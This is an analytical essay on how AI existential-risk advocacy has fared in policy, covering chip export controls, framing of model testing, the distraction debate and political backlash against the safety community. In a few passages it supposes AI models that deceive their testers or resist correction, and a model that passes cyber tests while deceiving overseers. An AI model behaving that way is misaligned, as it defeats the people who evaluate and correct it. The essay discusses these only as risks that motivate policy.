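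But officials had other reasons for the controls, and others had already used or recommended similar measures. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, but suppliers replied that their goods did not ship from the United States. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that covers goods made anywhere in the world with American inputs or know-how. A commission on AI and national security that Congress had set up recommended export controls in 2021. Gregory Allen, an analyst at another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that this commission and CSET were the two most influential outside institutions on the question.

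Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was also a powerful sponsor of the policy. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls him an architect of the controls. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan, which a former official said made the work more urgent. The next month Sullivan said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China. Chhabra has explained the controls in much the same terms, asking in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* how long America and its allies can keep their advantage in chipmaking.

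Reporters have established who paid for CSET, what its scholars wrote and which jobs they took. They have not shown that fear of extinction led any of these people to draft the controls, or that the controls depended on them. Matheny, who went on to run RAND, did tell an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls". That remark fits the rules revised that month, but it is little evidence of what happened in 2022.

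The controls do illustrate policy fit. They used performance limits that engineers could measure and a licensing system that already existed. A former Commerce official said that Biden's staff took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The controls also served an aim that both parties shared.

The case for staying ahead of China persuaded one president to impose the export controls, but the next was willing to trade parts of them away. In August 2025 the second Trump administration dropped its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for a 15 percent cut of the sales. Trump later announced that Nvidia could ship the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, which the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch called a disaster in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Former officials told The Wire China that trade negotiations had taken priority over export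 controls.

### Leaving extinction until later

Some people in the AI safety community have concluded from this that advocates should start with a harm the listener already recognises, such as a chatbot that endangers children, and raise extinction once they have the listener's attention. They still accept that the risk of extinction is real and want research on it to continue.

Advocates of fitting policymakers' priorities argue that independent tests, audits and compulsory reports of serious incidents would help a regulator deal with both dangerous companion chatbots and models that deceive their developers. Their favourite precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of public anger about what social media showed to children and which ministers have kept extending. If AI law develops in the same way, starting with a narrow law would do little harm. Nobody has yet shown that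 it will, and advocates of speaking plainly about existential risk expect that it won't, because they think a second law is harder to pass than the first.

### One proposal, written twice

The difference is easier to see with a single proposal. Suppose an advocate wants the government to test powerful AI models before companies release them. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, took a text by MIRI as their example of the existential-risk position. It holds that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". A justification that starts there might read:

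> Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the aims its developers intended. If it has other aims, it could disempower or kill everyone, and we might have no chance to correct the mistake. The government should therefore test each frontier model before release and block any that deceives its testers or resists correction.

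The other version starts from what the official already does:

> This agency helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend their computer systems. New AI models can find flaws in software faster than its owners can repair them, and criminals will soon have access to similar models. If companies let us test their models 30 days before release, we can find the worst flaws first and help people fix them.

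| | Starting from extinction | Starting from existing duties |
|---|---|---|
| What the official must believe | AI may surpass people, acquire harmful aims and defeat attempts to stop it | Models can find serious software flaws, and attackers will exploit them |
| What testers look for | Deception and resistance to correction | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws |
| What happens after a worrying result | The company may not release the model | Owners repair their software, and the company then releases the model |
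| What authority the agency needs | A new power to forbid release | Existing duties and the company's consent |

An official can check the beliefs in the second version by asking her own technicians to try a model on her agency's software. The beliefs in the first version are mostly about systems that nobody has built, and experts disagree about them. To accept the first version, she would also have to believe that a test can catch a system capable of deceiving its testers.

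Another weakness of the first version is that its premises support much more than its conclusion. A model that could kill everyone could presumably do so from the company's own computers before it was released. An official who took the argument seriously might ask why the advocate wants only a test. MIRI's text accordingly calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly.

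The June 2026 order closely resembles the second version. It even directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities with software flaws. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues), Tess deBlanc-Knowles saw a clear benefit in letting the government strengthen its own systems before each new model comes out. Still, this is one order, signed soon after a model had alarmed officials about this same threat. Nobody tried the extinction version on the same officials in the same month, so we can't say how much the wording contributed.

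### Who paid for what officials liked

Officials can choose a well-made evaluation only if one already exists. Many of the people who developed tests for dangerous AI behaviour did so because they feared losing control of AI, and some of their funders shared that fear. Concern about existential risk may therefore have motivated the work and its funding, and officials may then have adopted the tests because they fit policy priorities. If so, the two explanations are compatible because they describe successive stages.

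The chip controls seem to have followed a similar sequence. Officials took up CSET's ideas because they suited policy towards China, but Open Philanthropy's funding had given the think tank the time and staff to develop those ideas in detail.

Pi and colleagues come close to this point when they compare the AI safety community with their own field. They say that behavioural researchers often approach governments through isolated projects with no common strategy, and they recommend learning from how the safety community presents its evidence. But that community also had rich donors who would pay for years of work before any official asked for it, so a field that copies only the presentation may not have the same success.

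### Fitting too well

The second justification for testing has a gap, because a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers could easily pass. The official would have done everything the proposal asked, but the danger that prompted the advocate to visit her would remain. She might even come to value the tests for a different reason. Jen Roberts, another of the experts whom Brookie and colleagues brought together, expected the June order to give the United States an advantage in offensive cyber operations.

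The chip controls raise the same worry on a larger scale. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would require an agreement between America and China, and controls that officials adopted to beat China may make that agreement harder to reach. But if the main danger is that a Chinese company overtakes more careful American ones, the controls could reduce it. People who fear extinction can therefore reasonably disagree about whether adopting the controls made it less likely.

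The head of CeSIA argues that a recommendation is "brittle" when officials adopt it without understanding the reasons for it, because nobody in the government can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. As an example of how this starts, the essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. They worried that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would dismiss the whole letter, so the final text named no risks, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. Its head nevertheless accepts that bluntness may be unwise in a first meeting, particularly if the advocate can win something that does not depend on officials understanding catastrophic risk.

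The policy-fit explanation also treats officials' priorities as fixed, when other people are constantly trying to change them. The essay cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Those meetings presumably influenced what the officials considered realistic by the end of the year. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue, more theoretically, that shared stories about technology shape what governments fund and which rules they consider. They recommend pragmatic regulation over stories of doom or limitless progress, but if they are right about the influence of stories, an advocate who never tells officials about loss of control leaves others to decide what those officials worry about.

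The value of starting with a threat officials already recognise depends largely on whether they go on to consider the unfamiliar one. In the CeSIA director's meetings with ministerial advisers, the news about Mythos helped with cyber risk, but "people stopped there", and some asked whether it was just hype. This is one advocate's experience, and the essay warns readers to discount its claims because its author runs an organisation that does this kind of work. It also says that almost nobody has systematically studied how to convince people of the problem, including how to get an adviser who worries about cyberattacks to worry about loss of control.

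## The case that it displaced present harms and divided potential allies

Many of the strongest critics of the 2023 warnings also wanted governments to regulate AI. They had spent years documenting discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions, and they thought talk of extinction made it harder to get anyone to act on those problems. If they are right, the AI safety community gained its hearing partly by drawing attention away from people who might have been its allies.

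The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four were among the first to answer the letter, and DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, and they agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide these matters. But they said the letter addressed none of the harms already taking place: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading prejudice, and a few people were gaining too much power.

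They also disliked the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes software sound responsible for what its builders do. They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls to have a say. Someone who feared extinction could support nearly all of this. The disagreement was mostly about the letter's priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

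In June the journal *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in it. The first is that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other, which brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a war with AI weapons more likely. The second is the familiar complaint that executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

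These complaints are easier to judge separately. If talk of extinction helps companies write the rules, or drives away people who also want regulation, it directly harms the AI safety community's chances of getting good laws adopted. The complaint that extinction is too speculative is mainly about priorities, although officials who share it will be hard to persuade. The complaint about limited attention is partly about who gets heard, which is a matter of access, and partly about which problems deserve attention.

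### Limited attention

The distraction hypothesis starts from the plausible premise that if a committee spends its only hearing on AI discussing superintelligence, it has no time left for biased hiring software. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first diverts "valuable resources and legislative attention". But worrying about one danger of AI may well lead people to worry about others, and the time spent on extinction may come from subjects unrelated to AI.

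Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all the other participants were American.

Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and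 how great the impact would be.

| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |

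The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. In the first experiment, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Whatever they had read, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

One result does point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Their conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction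 is fair, though they put it rather more confidently in their title.

The experiments also can't show much about institutions. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas an official may hear about extinction from colleagues, lobbyists and newspapers for months. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, but a legislature has limited time, so work on one bill leaves less time for others. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

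### Money, searches and laws

In a late 2023 essay that Swoboda and colleagues use as evidence, someone who works in AI governance looked for signs that existential risk had displaced present harms on institutions' agendas. The writer is closer to the AI safety community than to its critics, but published the figures and admitted that each kind of evidence was weak on its own.

Two organisations working on present harms received larger grants after the spring of 2023. If donors had moved their money to existential risk, such organisations should have found it harder to raise funds. In August that year the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present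 harms, but set no deadline.

That rules out a collapse in funding, but we don't know how much these organisations would have received without the warnings. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so August 2023 was early to look. Critics also complain that the other side has far more money, and steady funding does not answer that complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Donors can create a large imbalance without taking money from anyone, especially when much of it comes from people who would not otherwise have funded AI work.

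To measure public attention, the essay's author used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for AI ethics fell very slightly. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that no hidden cause affects interest in both existential risk and the other topic, which the author conceded was false. Many searches for copyright are also unrelated to AI. On Twitter, several prominent critics, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers faster during and after the scare than before it.

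On policy, the essay cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks. Buolamwini, who had warned that month that attention was being diverted from present harms, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British safety summit that November looked more like a case of displacement, since three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

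The evidence therefore counts fairly strongly against a sudden loss of money or public interest in 2023. It is less informative about whose meetings officials cancelled or what regulators stopped investigating. The author came to think that both sides were arguing about the wrong thing, because their underlying disagreement is about how large the risk is. People who consider extinction a real possibility will think it deserves the attention it gets, and people who consider it a fantasy will call any attention a distraction.

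### Whether extinction talk serves companies

Kayser-Bril (2026), who works at AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he argues that they advertise a catastrophe that has not happened, which makes documented harms seem small and lets them claim that only they can control what they are building. He notes that even the nuclear industry never tried this. He contrasts it with the approach of American cigarette companies, several of whose heads met in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of directly disputing the evidence against smoking. Other industries later copied them.

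He does not claim to have evidence of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept using it. He also oversimplifies what came before. He writes that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but that year's White House report did mention extinction.

Müller and Spielkamp give a commercial reason why companies might prefer to talk about extinction risk. If AI stays under control, the risk costs them nothing, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. But a rule about biased lending software or training data would cost them money this year.

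*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists other ways companies might benefit from talk of extinction. It makes their products seem powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It lets executives call for regulation of future systems while avoiding regulation of the ones they sell now. It may also lead to burdensome rules that large companies can afford and small competitors cannot. Some critics say that extinction talk weakens regulation and others say that it brings too much, and these claims need separate evidence.

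Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the distraction hypothesis as a formal argument so that they could test each step. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

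Talk of existential risk is a distraction if it has an effect that takes attention from present harms. For each proposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from those harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than concern about existential risk, since it could have both attracted the money and frightened people. Companies and governments could also spend some of the new money on present harms.

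AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so are executives in other rich industries. Tobacco and energy companies influenced policy for decades while playing down their risks, so AI companies presumably did not need a story about extinction to get policymakers' attention. Academics and campaigners with nothing to sell also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who press for self-regulation could divert attention from present harms, but they blame this on the profit motive.

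They found little sign that companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which does not suggest that the company wanted to publicise danger. Frightening politicians would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.

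Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, so he was evidently able to consider both issues.

Even if all four effects were real, the second premise could be false, because attention to one kind of risk may increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might want companies to remove prejudice and abuse from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to help.

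I is reasonable to accept that conclusion about investment, but their treatment of executives is less convincing.

Critics can argue that talk of extinction made companies' influence easier to use without claiming that it created that influence, and the comparison with tobacco does not rule this out. Newsom vetoed a proposal about catastrophic risk, but the veto is not evidence of how much legislative time the proposal used. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

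The charge against companies is most persuasive when a warning comes without a policy. An executive could sign the extinction statement without giving anything up, because it proposed no specific policy. The charge is much less persuasive against MIRI, which demands a worldwide halt that would close the most valuable part of these companies' business.

### Speculation and the standard of evidence

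Other critics think existential risk should get little attention because the evidence for it is poor. When Geoffrey Hinton began his warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, told readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues at greater length that none of the developments needed for a superintelligent machine to cause a catastrophe had yet appeared, and that researchers should therefore assign the danger a low probability and deal first with lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power. That judgement is based on the evidence in December 2025, and new systems could overturn it.

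Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they distrust the arithmetic longtermists use to compare them with other problems. If a trillion people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation. That makes it look better than almost anything that helps people now. But the probability is a guess, and the calculation has no obvious way to account for dignity or rights. It also gives more weight to dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights abuses might weaken democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against a grave threat, but few longtermists study this possibility.

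The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature*'s editorial within weeks, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he says he thinks *Nature* made a more basic mistake. The worse a possible disaster is, he argues, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to be having, because missing a real one is much worse. For the same reason, Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set existential risk aside.

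Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Engineers warned in January 1986 that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. With AI, a failure could kill eight billion. Price bases his acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and he regards even that as a crude upper limit.

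Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent, which is 500,000 times the aviation figure. Even if the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times too high by that standard.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp make much the same point when they say that surveys of experts collect opinions, not frequencies. Price answers that NASA had no large trials of frozen rocket seals either, and that people have to work with rough estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. The second objection is that anyone could block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome with a tiny probability. Price accepts that this is a problem in general, but says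 the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

This is a good argument for investigating existential risk, and it doesn't depend on there being trillions of future people. It does not show how much money the investigation should get, or that advocates should mention extinction first. The same principle would justify research into the slower political collapse that Müller and Spielkamp describe. Price treats *Nature*'s remarks about companies mainly as an attack on scientists' motives, which leaves open whether companies benefit from warnings that scientists give sincerely. He wants one community to work on both kinds of risk.

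### Lost allies

That community would be hard to assemble. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that more than 80 percent of research collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies most present harms. A few people provided most of the links between the two fields, and removing even some of them from the analysis made the fields much more separate.

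Some of this distance comes from the fields' different origins rather than from concern about extinction. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic fairness and the social study of technology, while AI safety has roots in control theory. People with such different training would probably have written few papers together anyway. The tension also predates 2023, so that year's statements cannot have created it.

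Warnings about extinction do seem to have worsened the division between people in AI safety and researchers working on present harms. Bristow and colleagues describe researchers who struggled for years to get attention and funding for present harms, sometimes at a cost to their careers, and then watched newcomers get both. Some people in AI safety dismissed their work as "pet issues" or gloated about the press coverage. People in AI safety complained that critics called them fearmongers or compared them to a religion instead of answering their arguments. Yet both groups distrusted AI companies, wanted stronger regulation and supported many of the same policies. Some of the critics wanted people who warn of extinction to acknowledge that companies benefit from the warning, which is a fairly small concession.

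Two years earlier, Stix and Maas (2021) had explained in *Bridging the Gap* how such a quarrel could make both sides lose access. Officials who see experts fighting over their attention may start to treat them as rival interest groups and discount what each says. That fits Cross's view that experts persuade governments more easily when they are united. Stix and Maas give the example of nanotechnology, where a public dispute between two scientists in 2003 reduced a complicated subject to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed on specific goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. These cases are suggestive, but they do not show that any AI law failed because the two groups quarrelled.

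### Agreeing on measures and not on reasons

Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups support the same policies without agreeing on the reasons. They borrowed this idea, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", from constitutional law. Such agreements suit people who urgently need to act but are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon. Countries with very different beliefs accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

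They suggested four subjects: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that manipulates people. On each, people with different concerns could ask a legislator for the same restriction. A campaigner might oppose manipulative systems because companies use them to exploit customers today, while someone who worries about the far future might oppose them because a government could use them to make its own values permanent.

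Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out how far it went. It may also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Stix and Maas worried most that people would agree on something too vague to matter, such as "responsible AI development", and advised settling on concrete measures, for instance a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

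Müller and Spielkamp doubt that the two sides can have a genuine dialogue while longtermists use a calculation in which a large enough future outweighs any present harm. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) are more hopeful and recommend that researchers from both fields work on problems they share. Stix and Maas's proposal requires less than dialogue or joint research, because people can sign the same letter without changing each other's minds. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* gave people in AI safety their own reason to sign by arguing that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

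People from different parts of the field have since worked together in roughly this way. Bristow and colleagues list three open letters as examples. One asked the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, another called for restrictions on deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and the third asked for a safe harbour for independent researchers who test AI systems. The EU did include general-purpose models, but many others were lobbying on the same question, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The request for a safe harbour is perhaps the clearest case of agreement without shared reasons, because a researcher looking for racial bias and one looking for signs of deception both need to test a company's model without the company suing them or closing their accounts.

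## The case that it provoked political opposition

The critics in AI ethics wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Some opponents of regulation found talk of extinction very useful in arguing against it.

On this view, people who warn of the end of the world are easy to portray as a sect. Much of the AI safety community's money also came from a few donors linked to effective altruism, so opponents could describe dozens of organisations as one billionaire's project. When the community asked for laws, companies that disliked the proposals could attack the people behind them and say little about what the laws required. The subject could then become politicised like climate change, as Critch and Krueger had feared in 2020. Politicisation would do the most damage at the last stage of access, because a new government may undo whatever it associates with the other side.

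### How "doomer" spread

"Doomer" was already internet slang for people who expected society to collapse, often because of climate change or oil shortages. In arguments about AI, it came to mean anyone who thought advanced systems might kill everyone, including people who put the chance at a few percent. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible, used the word as an insult.

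The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests heavily in AI, brought the charge to a much larger audience. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published a week after the extinction statement of May 2023, he wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult and had attracted wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest funders until FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, and listed "existential risk" among the names for what he described as a long campaign against technology.

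A month later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators concluded that doomers had tried to wreck the leading AI company. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But it reported in March 2024, after commentators had been blaming effective altruism for nearly four months.

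Reporters were also following effective-altruist money in Washington, including the money that paid the Horizon fellows. The Washington Examiner noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such arrangements a conflict of interest. He described the fellows as staff the AI industry had inserted into Congress, although other critics accuse them of wanting to strangle the industry.

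By 2025 people in the White House were making these charges. That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay admitting he was afraid of what AI companies were building. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture is when regulators come to serve the interests of the companies they regulate.) He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was accusing the company of exploiting fears about AI, whereas Andreessen had mostly accused people of believing them.

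People who distrust AI companies have since used the picture of a sect too. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accused Anthropic of making pious claims about averting an apocalypse while bringing one closer. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that Wall Street was making "some very weird people very wealthy".

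### Large companies and the race with China

Andreessen also made an argument that was better than his insults, borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle noticed that laws restricting the sale of alcohol benefited both Baptists, who supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who made money selling alcohol illegally. In AI, Andreessen said, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are executives who want protection from competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually won, and gave the example of American banking reform after 2008, which he said had left the largest banks larger than before.

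Regulation burdens small AI developers more than large ones, mostly because of fixed costs. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost a developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $10 million. A licensing requirement is worse for the start-up, because it may have to pay its staff for months while it waits for permission. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download may also be unable to meet a duty to prevent misuse, because they cannot control what other people do with the models.

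Opponents could point to a real example of an AI company supporting regulation that could benefit it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He may well have been sincere, but OpenAI could have afforded a licence that smaller competitors might not.

Opponents of regulation argue that American law does not bind Chinese companies, so if America slows down and China does not, Chinese developers may catch up or take the lead and build the dangerous system anyway. Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. Opponents add that the burden of regulation is certain while the danger is a conjecture, and that nobody has said what observation would disprove it. Price replies that a small chance of a huge loss justifies precautions, but this supports a precaution only if it makes the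 loss less likely, and an American pause might not do that if it lets a less careful developer take the lead.

These objections are strong against a national licence or a pause in one country, but much weaker against the state laws that Sacks complained about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in response that the California law his company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, similarly requires only the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols. Publishing these plans would be very unlikely to make America lose its lead over China.

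The industry has also split over safety laws. Anthropic has funded the campaign for them, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funds the other side, and Meta set up its own super PAC partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to Gold, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. A super PAC is an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. A simple story about capture does not predict this split, because if the laws protected large AI companies, we might expect those companies to fund the campaign for them. Anthropic could still gain if the rules suited its way of working better than its rivals', so Sacks's suspicion isn't absurd, but he would need evidence that the company wants the laws for that reason.

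### Paris, and a new name for the institute

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told delegates at an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He repeated the argument about regulatory capture, advising governments to ask who benefits when a dominant company requests safety rules. America and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

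Vance's speech can be read as a backlash against the AI safety community, but he spent much of it on European technology law and on what he considered censorship, neither of which has much to do with extinction. France had also chosen the name "AI Action Summit" and a much wider agenda in 2024, before Trump's election, and President Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment.

On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was to resist burdensome foreign rules, examine rival countries' AI systems and concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

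The reorganisation removed "safety" from the name but kept a government body that tests advanced models, and by 2026 more companies had agreed to government testing. The community may have lost government attention to the risk of losing control of AI, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens and was missing from Lutnick's examples. This is fairly good evidence that speculative dangers had become a liability with this administration, but it does little to show that they caused the reorganisation, since Lutnick's own complaint was about censorship.

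### The campaign against Alex Bores

Opponents of regulation had by then begun raising money for the 2026 elections. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including a16z, Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All of the $25 million that the main group raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from a16z and its two founders.

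The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December. He also campaigned for independent safety tests and a possible kill switch in case AI development turned catastrophic. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reported that the super PAC's heads called his legislation "ideological" and said it would "handcuff" America's advantage in AI.

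Voters saw rather different messages. The first advertisement, in December, criticised Bores for wanting states to regulate AI, but the second, in January, attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Its narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" (Wright, 2026, *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*). Bores denied having worked on the ICE contract and said he had left the company because of it. The advertisement came from an affiliate of the network that Palantir co-founder Lonsdale was helping to fund.

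In March the same affiliate mailed voters a leaflet saying "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were paying for the campaign. TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores* reports that state records confirm the leaflet's figure of more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network. The leaflet used the community's association with its most notorious donor, as Andreessen had in 2023, so that part of the alleged mechanism clearly operated in this race.

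No news report on these advertisements describes one that mentioned extinction. The reports do not cover everything the super PAC sent out, and some of the other material may have been more obscure. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on an effective altruism forum, reproduces a complaint from his campaign that the super PAC had mailed obscure quarrels from "tech Twitter" to people who had never heard the word "doomer". The campaign did not quote the leaflets, and it was trying to make them sound ridiculous.

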